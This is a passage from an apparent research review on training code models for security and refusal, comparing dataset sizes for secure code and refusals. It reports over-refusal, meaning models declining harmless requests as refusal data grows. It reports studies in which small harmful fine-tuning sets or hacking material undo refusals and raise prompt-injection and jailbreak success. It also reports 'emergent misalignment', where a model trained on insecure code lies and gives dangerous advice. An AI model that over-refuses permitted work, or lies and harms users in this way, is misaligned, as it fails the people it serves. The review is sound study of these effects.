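From the smallest training set to the largest, the secure share rose in five of the eight settings and fell in three. The share of valid programs also rose in five settings, but both shares rose in only two. Li and colleagues highlight the largest rise in the secure share, from 62.5% to 79.2% in the first row. With the same model and training method, the secure share for C++ fell by almost 19 percentage points.

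Much of this variation is probably noise. When CodeLlama's training set grew from 500 commits to 507, the share of its C++ programs that were secure rose from 66.1% to 83.6% with LoRA, and seven more commits are unlikely to have caused that. With about 70 valid programs per setting, chance can move a share by roughly 11 points either way, and possibly by more, because programs written for the same three tasks are not fully independent. Li and colleagues also made four passes over every dataset, so the larger sets brought more updates as well as more fixes. They give no results for the original models on these three tasks, so we can't tell how much the first 100 commits achieved. The experiment doesn't show a steady benefit from more data, though it can't rule out a modest one.

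### Synthetic data and the effect of size

Real fixes are scarce, so later researchers had language models produce the training data. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *PROSEC* that only about 0.7% of the requests in a standard coding dataset led a model to write code with a detectable weakness. They used another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rewrite ordinary coding requests so that a programmer would be likely to make a particular mistake. For example, a request to find the first non-repeating character in a text might become a request for a web application that does this and displays the original text, which can easily allow cross-site scripting.

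Xu and colleagues then had the model they wanted to improve answer these requests. When a static analyser found a weakness, they showed the model the alert and asked it to fix its own code. They paired the vulnerable and fixed versions for preference training, with the fixed version as the preferred answer. Models could often repair weaknesses they had introduced once they were shown the alert, so part of the problem is that they don't apply what they have learned when they first write the code.

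ProSec uses preference training rather than SFT, so its results are not directly comparable with SafeCoder's original ones. But Xu and colleagues also ran preference training on SafeCoder's pairs, which allows a fairer comparison of the data. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's vulnerability rate fell from 52.0% to 40.3% with SafeCoder's data and to 26.0% with ProSec's. Phi-3-mini's rate fell from 50.6% to 44.7% with SafeCoder's data and to 33.5% with ProSec's. Scores for writing working code mostly stayed steady or improved.

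ProSec's dataset was about seven times as large as SafeCoder's, so its advantage could have come from size alone. Xu and colleagues checked this by training on a random subset of ProSec with as many examples as SafeCoder. They measured the results on a sample of the test tasks:

| Training data | Vulnerability rate | Working code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| SafeCoder | 33.1% | 43.4% |
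| ProSec, same size as SafeCoder | 28.9% | 47.0% |
| ProSec, full size | 25.0% | 45.2% |

With datasets of equal size, ProSec's vulnerability rate was 4.2 points lower than SafeCoder's. Using ProSec's full dataset lowered the rate by another 3.9 points but also reduced working code by 1.8 points. About half of ProSec's security advantage therefore came from the content of its data and half from the amount. Adding data also had sharply diminishing returns, since the small subset had already cut the rate by 11.9 points.

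Attributing half of ProSec's advantage to the content of its data may overstate the effect of content. Xu and colleagues selected their training pairs with the type of static analyser that the benchmark's developers use, while SafeCoder used CodeQL for its data. Some of ProSec's advantage could therefore come from training data that better matches the benchmark's grader.

A large set of secure-code examples can also make a model less useful if the mixture has too few ordinary examples. Xu and colleagues found that a model trained only on security pairs may add safeguards where they make no sense, such as cleaning text for a web page in a program that only prints to the screen. They therefore added pairs that favor the ordinary answer to an ordinary request. When they kept a random tenth of these pairs, the vulnerability rate fell to 6.0%, the lowest in that comparison, but the share of working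 code dropped to 12.3%. When they kept 70%, the vulnerability rate was 30.9% and the share of working code was 47.3%.

### More examples, or more kinds of weakness?

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025), published by the same group a year after the commit-count study, built two datasets by giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet descriptions and examples from the CWE catalogue. For the first, the models wrote vulnerable programs and then fixed them, and CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube, had to agree on the result. Only 475 of 1,560 programs had the intended weakness, and these yielded 856 pairs covering 25 weakness types. For the second, the models wrote secure programs directly, producing 15,600 examples covering 44 types. Generating them cost about $224.

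Li and colleagues tested four models on CWEBench, their own set of 93 tasks covering 44 weakness types, and used CodeQL to evaluate the code. They also used the test-based benchmark CWEval. The CWEval columns in the table give the share of tasks on which the first program was both correct and secure.

| Model | CWEBench: before | 865 secure programs | 15,600 secure programs | CWEval: before | 856 pairs | 15,600 secure programs |
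|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% | 61.9% | 69.8% | 8.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% | 49.1% | 57.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 12.5% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% | 66.2% | 67.5% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

The 865 secure programs are a smaller version of the large dataset. They still cover every combination of weakness and language, but with about 11 examples of each instead of 200, so the two datasets differ in the number of examples but not in coverage. On average, the first 865 examples raised the secure share by 9.0 points, and the other 14,735 raised it by another 5.4. CodeGen2 was an exception, gaining almost nothing from the small set and 7.9 points from the rest. Li and colleagues trained for two passes over each dataset, so models trained on the large one also received about 18 times as many updates.

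On CWEval, training on the 856 pairs worked almost exactly as well as training on the 15,600 secure programs. The two datasets differ in more than size, but the result suggests that much of the large dataset's lead on CWEBench reflects a better fit with CodeQL, or more secure code that still doesn't do its task. Li and colleagues also tested the published SafeCoder versions of CodeLlama and Mistral. These beat the original models by 13.0 and 8.9 points on CWEBench but did slightly worse than the originals on CWEval, where they solved 7.1% and 11.5% of tasks both correctly and securely.

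Training on 865 secure programs covering 44 weakness types gave no consistent advantage on CWEBench over training on 856 pairs covering 25. The broader set scored 2.8 points higher for StarCoder-1B and 0.7 higher for Mistral, the same for CodeGen2, and 2.5 lower for CodeLlama. But the training methods also differed. Li and colleagues used standard SFT for the secure programs, while for the pairs they used SafeCoder's special losses and added ordinary coding data to preserve usefulness. Those losses added 5 to 12 points in SafeCoder's own experiments, so they could have cancelled out a real benefit from broader coverage. A cleaner test would use one training method and equal numbers of examples, and vary only the number of weakness types.

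Fine-tuning on the small set of pairs also lowered CodeGen2's HumanEval score from 15.3% to 8.1% and StarCoder-1B's from 11.7% to 6.7%, while CodeLlama's and Mistral's scores rose. With fine-tuning on the 15,600 secure programs instead, CodeGen2's score rose by a point and StarCoder-1B's fell by less than one.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

In 2024, He and colleagues found that simply asking models to write secure code, without collecting any new training data, helped only a little. A general request raised the share of secure code by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points, and naming the exact weakness to avoid raised it by 2.7 to 7.7 points.

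In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) report that prompts work better with newer models. They compared SFT with three kinds of prompt on ten coding tasks in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. One prompt showed the model insecure code to avoid, and another listed security practices to follow. The third, called meta prompting, had the model write its own instructions for secure coding and then follow them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model separately for each language, using only 54 secure examples each time.

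Across four models, fine-tuning reduced the number of programs with at least one weakness by 63% to 68%, while meta prompting, the best of the prompts, reduced it by 40% to 54%. The difference was small in some cases, and for o4-mini in Python, meta prompting achieved the larger reduction, 85% against 80%. Results varied more between languages than between models. Fine-tuning cut the number of programs with weaknesses by 87% in Go and 80% in Python, but by only 51% in JavaScript and 41% in Java.

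These reductions do not mean that 54 examples are enough in general, because each model had trained on about five secure solutions to each of the ten tasks in the main test. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tested the models on three new tasks involving weakness types from the training data. Most of the benefit seems to have carried over, but unevenly. The total severity of weaknesses in GPT-4.1's Python code fell by 83% on the new tasks, compared with 74% on the old ones. For DeepSeek's Java code, it fell by 61% on the new tasks, compared with 79% on the old ones.

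The type of weakness also mattered. Fine-tuning eliminated SQL injection in all four models, as did several of the prompts. Improper input validation was much harder to eliminate, and fine-tuning o4-mini reduced it by only 33%. SQL injection has a standard remedy that works almost everywhere, whereas the right way to validate input depends on what the program is for. More examples of a standard remedy may soon become redundant, while models may need many varied examples to learn input validation.

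Fixing one weakness sometimes introduced another. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared the weakness types in each set of ten programs before and after each change. New types appeared in 7.5% to 15% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the model, and in 12.5% to 32.5% after meta prompting. Some models tried to validate input with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, but wrote one so inefficient that an attacker could use it to stall the program. Others logged user input without cleaning it. Some of these new weaknesses may be due to chance, because a rare mistake can be absent from one set of ten programs and present in the next. Comparing two sets from the unchanged model would have shown how often that happens.

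### Weaknesses absent from the training data

A small dataset would be much more valuable if it also taught a model to avoid weaknesses that the dataset didn't cover. He et al. tested this with 15 Python tasks covering ten weakness types, such as passwords written into the code, that SafeCoder's training data did not include.

| Model | Change in secure share (points) | Without SafeCoder | With SafeCoder |
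|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +9.7 | 57.7% | 67.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | +1.1 | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | −0.5 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| StarCoder-1B | −4.0 | 61.4% | 57.4% |

The average gain was 1.6 points, compared with about 25 points for the same four models on the main test. Only Mistral improved noticeably, and He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly from one weakness type to another. This makes sense if the model is learning specific fixes, since learning to pass a customer's name safely to a database does not teach it where to store a password. The masked losses may also encourage narrow learning, because they train the model on the few tokens that distinguish one fix from one mistake.

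Larger and newer models might do better. Their responses to prompts suggest that many can already avoid common weaknesses, and fine-tuning could make them do so more often. The three new tasks in the 2026 comparison don't settle this, because they involved the same weakness types as the training examples. Until researchers show broader transfer, developers have good reason to expect protection mainly against the weaknesses their data covers. PurpCode's training data covers 90 weakness types, far more than SafeCoder's 25 but under a tenth of the CWE catalogue.

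## How many refusal examples are enough?

A few hundred refusal examples can make a small model decline most openly harmful requests. Adding more examples of the same kind improves safety on those requests only slightly, and it makes the model decline harmless requests more often. Most of the evidence comes from general conversation, and refusals learned there can fail in a model that is also trained on code.

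### The first dose-response curve

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how a model's behaviour changes as the amount of safety data increases. They took 20,000 ordinary requests, with their answers, from the public Alpaca dataset and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures, and the three models behaved similarly.

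Without any safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. To grade more answers, they trained a second model on human ratings to score harmfulness from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with only 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the mixture. Using 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%) reduced it substantially, and adding more reduced it little further. The researchers chart the average scores but print only one, 1.22 on malicious instructions for the model trained with 500 safety examples.

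Adding safety examples hardly changed the fine-tuned LLaMA's ordinary usefulness. However many were added, a judge model rated its answers better than an older OpenAI model's 30% to 34% of the time, with no trend. But the added examples made the model more likely to refuse or give needless warnings on 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of questions that only sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 examples, it did so for more than half of the prompts. Most of the safety gain came with the first 1,000 examples, while over-refusal was still growing during the second 1,000. The safety gain levelled off except on prompts asking the model to justify a physically dangerous action, which it refused more often as examples were added.

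*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reduces this result to a rule of thumb: if refusals make up about 5% of the data, the model answers about 95% of toxic prompts safely. The 5% figure matches adding 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples. The 95% figure is harder to trace, because Bianchi and colleagues' main measure is an average score, not a share of prompts. The rule also gives only the refusals' share of the data, but their number may matter instead. The ordinary data stayed at 20,000 examples, so the number and share of refusals rose together, and either could explain the results.

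### Later sizes, and what the refusal says

Kim and Kim (2026) report the most thorough recent test of safety-data size in *Refuse without Refusal*. They mixed 1,024 Alpaca examples with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples and fine-tuned four pretrained models of seven to nine billion parameters. They also compared three versions of the safety examples: a bare refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), the refusal followed by a reason, and the reason alone. In the reason-only version, the answer to a request for help with counterfeiting declines by explaining that counterfeiting is illegal and has serious consequences, without using a stock phrase.

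With 256 bare refusals, the models complied with at most 5% of the harmful requests in one test set and 2% in another. With 2,048, they complied with at most 1% in both. So after the smallest set of refusals, there was little harmful compliance left to reduce. The table shows the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the models answered properly. Each cell gives the share after training on 256 safety examples, followed by the share after training on 2,048.

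| Model | Bare refusal | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% → 18% | 40% → 34% | 65% → 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 43% | 52% → 48% | 76% → 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 39% | 48% → 43% | 68% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% → 19% | 47% → 37% | 71% → 56% |

Training on eight times as many bare refusals made the models at most five percentage points safer, and they did 12 to 28 points worse on harmless prompts. Kim and Kim's result agrees with the 2023 result on the main point, and adds that the wording of the refusals matters more than their number. For every model, the largest set of refusals with reasons caused less over-refusal than the smallest set of bare refusals. Reasons cut down to one sentence worked about as well, so extra length doesn't explain the difference. Kim and Kim also trained two models with more than 70 billion parameters on the smallest number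 of examples and found the same pattern.

Models trained on reasons without refusals were slightly less safe. With 512 examples, Mistral complied with 12% of the requests in one of the harmful sets and Gemma with 11%, though both figures fell to 4% with the largest number of examples. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on the requests, and they may be too high for a developer worried about malware.

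The sweep can't show how few examples are enough, because its smallest dose already makes up 20% of the mixture. Its largest makes up 67%, far more than Bianchi and colleagues ever used. In the sweep, 256 examples containing both a refusal and a reason, in a mixture of 1,280, left 48% to 60% of harmless prompts without a proper answer. Bianchi and colleagues saw about as much over-refusal with 2,000 examples among 22,000. The share of refusals therefore seems to matter as well as their number, but the studies used different models, prompts and graders, and Kim and Kim counted partial refusals as failures. Nobody has settled the question with a factorial design.

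A few hundred examples also don't protect a model against jailbreaks, which are requests disguised or framed to get around its training. Kim and Kim tested their 256-example models on four jailbreak benchmarks. After training on bare refusals, Llama complied with 25% of the requests on average and Mistral with 27%. After training on reasons, they complied with 20% and 15%. The near-zero rates on plain requests did not predict these results. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to get past their models. Neither group tested conversations in which the harmful aim emerges over several turns.

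Kim and Kim also tested the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had released for public use. It answered 83% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 7% of the harmful ones, so a developer's full training process can do much better than adding a few hundred examples to Alpaca. Small sets of safety examples remain common in research. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used 200 safety examples in a set of 2,000, and STAR-1, a dataset built around safety reasoning, has 1,000 examples.

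### Do general refusals carry over to code?

A model trained to refuse harmful requests in one form may not refuse them in another. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Coding requests are nearly always instructions, which is one more reason to doubt that general refusal data carries over to them.

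Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Multitask Mayhem* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task: summarising papers, writing code, translating, or classifying financial news. They repeated each run with 200 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data, and again with the same proportion of examples from their own safety set, MultiTaskBench, which includes malicious coding requests. The table shows the percentage of 51 malicious coding prompts that each model answered. Llama answered 39.2% before this training.

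| Task in the fine-tuning data | No safety data | General safety data | MultiTaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing code | 90.2% | 60% | 14% |
| Translating | 25.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Classifying | 37.3% | 10% | 0% |

General refusals carried over well in three of the four cases, but not when the other examples were all code, which is the case that matters for a coding assistant. The code-trained model still refused nearly all harmful requests for prose, complying with 4% before the safety data was added and none after, so testing it only on prose would have missed the problem. One plausible cause is that the training examples conflicted over how to begin an answer. A thousand examples had trained the model to reply with code, and 200 refusals of other kinds of request did little to train it when not to.

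The two safety sets made up the same share of the data, so the drop from 60% to 14% must come mostly from their content. With 51 prompts, that gap is far too large to be chance. But the effect also depended on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 48% of the malicious coding prompts after training on code, 12% when the general safety data was added, and 6% when MultiTaskBench was added instead. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the general data was enough to cut the rate from 16% to zero. Both models had refused more often to begin with, and Jan and colleagues trained them for five passes rather than one, so we can't tell from this comparison why they answered fewer malicious prompts with the general data.

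The loss of helpfulness seemed small. On ordinary coding tasks, GPT-4o-mini's rate of helpful answers fell from 99.2% to 95.2% with MultiTaskBench, Gemini's fell from 98% to 94.7%, and Llama's stayed at 100%. However, these tasks came from the same source as the harmless training data, so they would not show whether a model had begun to refuse security work.

Tests of malicious coding have a related weakness. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) points out that many of them mix requests for working malicious code with requests for security knowledge, without labelling which is which. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful knowledge requests and 50% of the code requests. On a test with four knowledge requests for every code request, its refusal rate is 86%. With the proportions reversed, the same model's rate is 59%. The paper provides 1,554 labelled prompts that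 keep the two kinds apart. Separating them is useful for training data too, because a developer who counts both as "refusal data" may have far fewer examples of refused code requests than the total suggests.

Code-writing models need their own tests for over-refusal. Liu and colleagues used 750 harmless prompts from CyberSecEval that ask for scripts a model could mistake for malicious ones. These prompts are wordy and mostly about cyberattacks, so the team also built XSCode, a set of 589 short coding requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Six graduate students chose them from more than 3,000 candidates. The team's 32-billion-parameter model responded appropriately to over 90% of the prompts and over-refused less than OpenAI's o4-mini on both tests. An answer passes XSCode only if it contains code and the analyser CodeGuru finds no weakness in it, so a low score can result from insecure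 code as well as refusals.

### How a word becomes a cue

Over-refusal results from what the training data contains. Suppose a dataset has 200 requests that mention a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and all of them are malicious and answered with a refusal. The model can predict the right kind of answer from the word "keylogger" alone. Training doesn't push it to learn anything about consent or secrecy, because using that information wouldn't lower its loss any further.

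A short calculation shows how harmless examples change this. Let $q$ be the share of requests containing the word that the data answers with a refusal. A model that looks only at the word does best by refusing with probability $q$, and its average loss on the choice between refusing and helping is then

$$H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

If all 200 requests end in refusals, $q$ is 1 and the loss is zero. If the developer adds 20 harmless keylogger requests with helpful answers, $q$ falls to 0.91 and the loss rises to about 0.30. With 200 harmless requests, $q$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. The word "keylogger" then no longer helps predict a refusal, so the model can only improve by using the rest of the request. Real models also bring knowledge from pretraining and see many cues at once, but the harmless examples still push them toward using the rest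 of the request.

The most informative harmless examples are therefore close copies of the harmful ones. In one such pair, a researcher wants to record the keystrokes of volunteers who have agreed to a typing study, and someone else wants to secretly record a flatmate's keystrokes. The two requests use nearly the same words for different purposes, so the model should use consent and concealment to decide which one to refuse.

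Bianchi and colleagues suspected that a lack of such examples had caused their models' over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tests this idea by extracting "refusal triggers", the cues in harmful training requests that a model learns to associate with refusing, and building harmless examples around them. Models trained with Alpaca as the harmless data became strongly over-cautious, while those trained with the matched examples refused far fewer harmless requests and balanced safety and usefulness better overall. In one comparison, on Llama 2, the matched data also made the model safer than Alpaca did. This helps explain why 20,000 ordinary instructions did not prevent over-refusal in the 2023 experiment, since hardly any of them would have contained the trigger words.

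Developers need good answers to these harmless partner prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes them from the model itself. The model answers each harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak, for instance because it involves role-play, four times. An answer that isn't a refusal becomes the training target, and prompts refused all four times are dropped. An eight-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time on these prompts, and the filter kept 91% of them. If every prompt had the same chance of being refused, the filter would have dropped only about one in a thousand. The model must therefore refuse certain prompts almost every time, and the method discards those prompts, where a counterexample might help most. A developer could fill the gap with answers from people or from another model.

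Changing the refusals themselves can also make a model less likely to refuse a prompt because of a single word. Kim and Kim compared reasons that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") with vague ones ("This kind of behavior is illegal"). When the reasons named the action, Llama answered 75% of harmless prompts instead of 63%, and Mistral answered 84% instead of 75%. Compliance with harmful requests also rose, by one to five percentage points. In a separate test, Kim and Kim put a few example answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. A model declined to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a program) when the examples contained refusals, but gave the command when they contained only reasons.

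Paired examples cannot teach a model to distinguish between users who type the same request, a limit that is especially relevant to code. A port scanner, which lists the services a computer offers to a network, is the same program whether its user is checking their own server or looking for a way into someone else's. The developer has to choose one policy for everyone or find out more about who is asking.

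### What the main laboratories report

The trade-off between the two kinds of error still appears in the largest commercial models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, working as a coding agent in its Claude Code software, refuses malicious cyber requests "much more reliably" than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, had the highest rate of helping with harmless and dual-use security tasks among the models tested and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses at rates comparable to those of other recent Claude models and still helps with harmless and dual-use security tasks.

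Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so that result describes the model more than the product. Users also meet classifiers, separate systems that screen for dangerous requests, and these can over-refuse by themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which can hand a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8. The testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that it handed over about 8% of tasks in a general test, mostly science questions. A refusal rate measured on a finished product therefore reveals little about its fine-tuning data. Jan and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect when they added a filter to the Llama model they had trained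 on code and general safety data. The filter cut its compliance with malicious coding requests from 60% to 6% with no further training.

Both laboratories now use information about the user to decide how to handle requests whose wording doesn't show whether they are harmful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing defensive work can apply for Mythos. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general release of GPT-6 Astra reviews code for weaknesses and patches them but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate an attack. A small group of testers gets fuller access first. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader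 range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Little is known about how many refusal examples were used to train these models. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI reports that it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and credits "new robustness safety training techniques" for the model's resistance to jailbreaks. That description doesn't specify whether OpenAI used more data, better data or a different method. The published dose-response curves therefore come from models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether a current frontier model would need more or fewer refusal examples than they did.

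## What do insecure code and hacking material in the data do?

Further fine-tuning can undo much of a model's training to refuse malicious requests. Insecure code, descriptions of hacking and even ordinary programs can have this effect, and sometimes the model also becomes less safe in areas well beyond code. The number of bad examples predicts little by itself, because the effect also depends on the harmless data mixed with them, the requests they answer and the model.

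### How little it takes to weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories, including malware. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and the table shows the share of answers graded 5.

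| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training Llama on ten examples took five parameter updates, and the same run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially. This fits the idea that refusing a request is close to a matter of style, which a few examples can change.

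Harmless data also made the models less safe, though to a smaller degree. One pass over Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Malware was one of the four categories in which harmless data weakened the models most consistently. Mixing refusals into Alpaca reversed only part of the increase. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 of these safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times its original rate.

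Both models are long out of date, and later researchers have mostly asked which harmless examples make a model less safe. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson compared gradients, the changes that single examples would make to a model's parameters. They picked the 100 harmless examples whose gradients most resembled those of harmful examples and least resembled those of refusals. More than 70% of attacks succeeded against a model fine-tuned on these examples, compared with 13% against one fine-tuned on 100 random examples from the same data.

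*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that the examples that damage safety tend to be long answers organized point by point. It argues that models normally respond to harmful requests with a short refusal, and that training on long, structured answers breaks this habit. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked model parameters during fine-tuning on harmless data and found that they drifted with each update in the direction that training on harmful data would have moved them.

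Figures from different studies are hard to compare. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run each experiment once, with one set of training settings, and that they disagree even on whether extra passes over the data make a model more harmful.

### Ordinary code as training data

A program is also a long, structured answer, so training on ordinary code might weaken refusals more than training on most other harmless data. Experiments by Jan and colleagues support this. Training on ordinary code at least doubled the share of malicious coding prompts that each of their three models answered, with a larger rise in Llama than in GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Training on summaries, translations or classification lowered the share in seven of nine cases and never raised it by more than two points.

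Code training also made Llama less likely to refuse harmful requests outside coding. It complied with every harmful translation request, up from 29.4%, and with 90.9% of harmful classification requests, up from 80.4%. Adding 200 general safety examples lowered those rates to 74% and 67.3%. Adding 200 examples from MultiTaskBench instead, which has refusals for all four kinds of task, lowered them to zero and 18%. As with coding requests, refusals came back mainly when the safety data matched the task.

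Llama's larger loss may come partly from its smaller training batches. Jan and colleagues used batches of two examples for Llama and 16 for the commercial models, and Qi and colleagues had found that smaller batches generally do more damage.

### Hacking material without working malware

Security teams have good reason to train models on attacks, since defenders need to recognise them. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) provides 54,928 pairs of requests and answers for this purpose, drawn from standards, vulnerability records, research papers, security exercises and known attacks. About 35% of the pairs concern malware, and 25% phishing and other ways of deceiving people. The paper calls the material "pseudo-malicious" because it describes attacks in steps and pseudocode but contains no working harmful code.

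ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on all of the data for ten passes. They tested safety with DeepEval, a program that generates attacks on language models and grades the replies. It targeted 25 weaknesses and disguised the attack on each in 11 ways, for a total of 275 attacks. They grouped the results under the ten main risks that OWASP, a security non-profit, lists for applications built on language models. Scores run from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The table shows the scores for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the model's instructions, next to accuracy on 10,000 questions about security.

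| Model | Prompt injection, before | After | Security knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 36.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 66.1% | 74.8% |

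Every model became less safe in all ten risk categories and more accurate on the questions. The gains in knowledge are less certain than they appear in the table, because ElZemity and colleagues give Llama 3 8B's original accuracy on an 80-question subset as 38.75% in one place and 81.25% in another, and they report trouble extracting answers from the models' replies. Some models may have scored higher only because they learned to answer in a form the scoring software could read.

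The loss of safety is too large to doubt, but its cause is less clear. Fine-tuning ran for about 69,000 updates (ten passes over this dataset in batches of eight), and the researchers trained no model for as long on harmless material, so some of the damage may have come from the amount of fine-tuning rather than its content. The ten categories mostly concern how easily someone can manipulate an application, so the scores don't measure how often a model complies with malicious requests.

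The same researchers repeated the test with Nvidia's garak in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025). Garak runs fixed sets of attacks and reports the share that succeed. Across four models, including a DeepSeek reasoning model that the first study did not cover, prompt injection succeeded 7.8% to 9.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 63.2% to 72.0% afterwards.

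ElZemity and colleagues then had a language model reword every pair in the dataset. The new version kept the technical content but added to each entry a warning about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. Models fine-tuned on this version failed 4.2% to 6.3% of the prompt-injection tests, fewer than the original models did. They still did worse than the original models in one of seven categories, misinformation.

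Both versions had the same number of pairs on the same subjects, so most of the difference must come from how the answers presented the material. This is better evidence about composition than the first study provides, but it doesn't show whether the models would refuse a plain request for malware or give instructions with a warning attached.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a program containing a security hole that neither the user nor the assistant mentioned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to unrelated questions, though none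 of this was in its training data. Betley's team named the effect "emergent misalignment".

According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model behaved this way only 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this "educational" version also passed the standard questions, even though its answers were identical to the original ones. Betley's team suggested that secretly giving a trusting user insecure code implies ill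 will on the assistant's part, whereas providing it for a legitimate request does not. SafeCoder's training pairs also include vulnerable programs, but its loss makes the model less likely to write them.

The educational control now looks weaker. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but when they framed the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and so did GPT-4o trained on the educational data, at 0.3%.

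### Why would bad code affect anything else?

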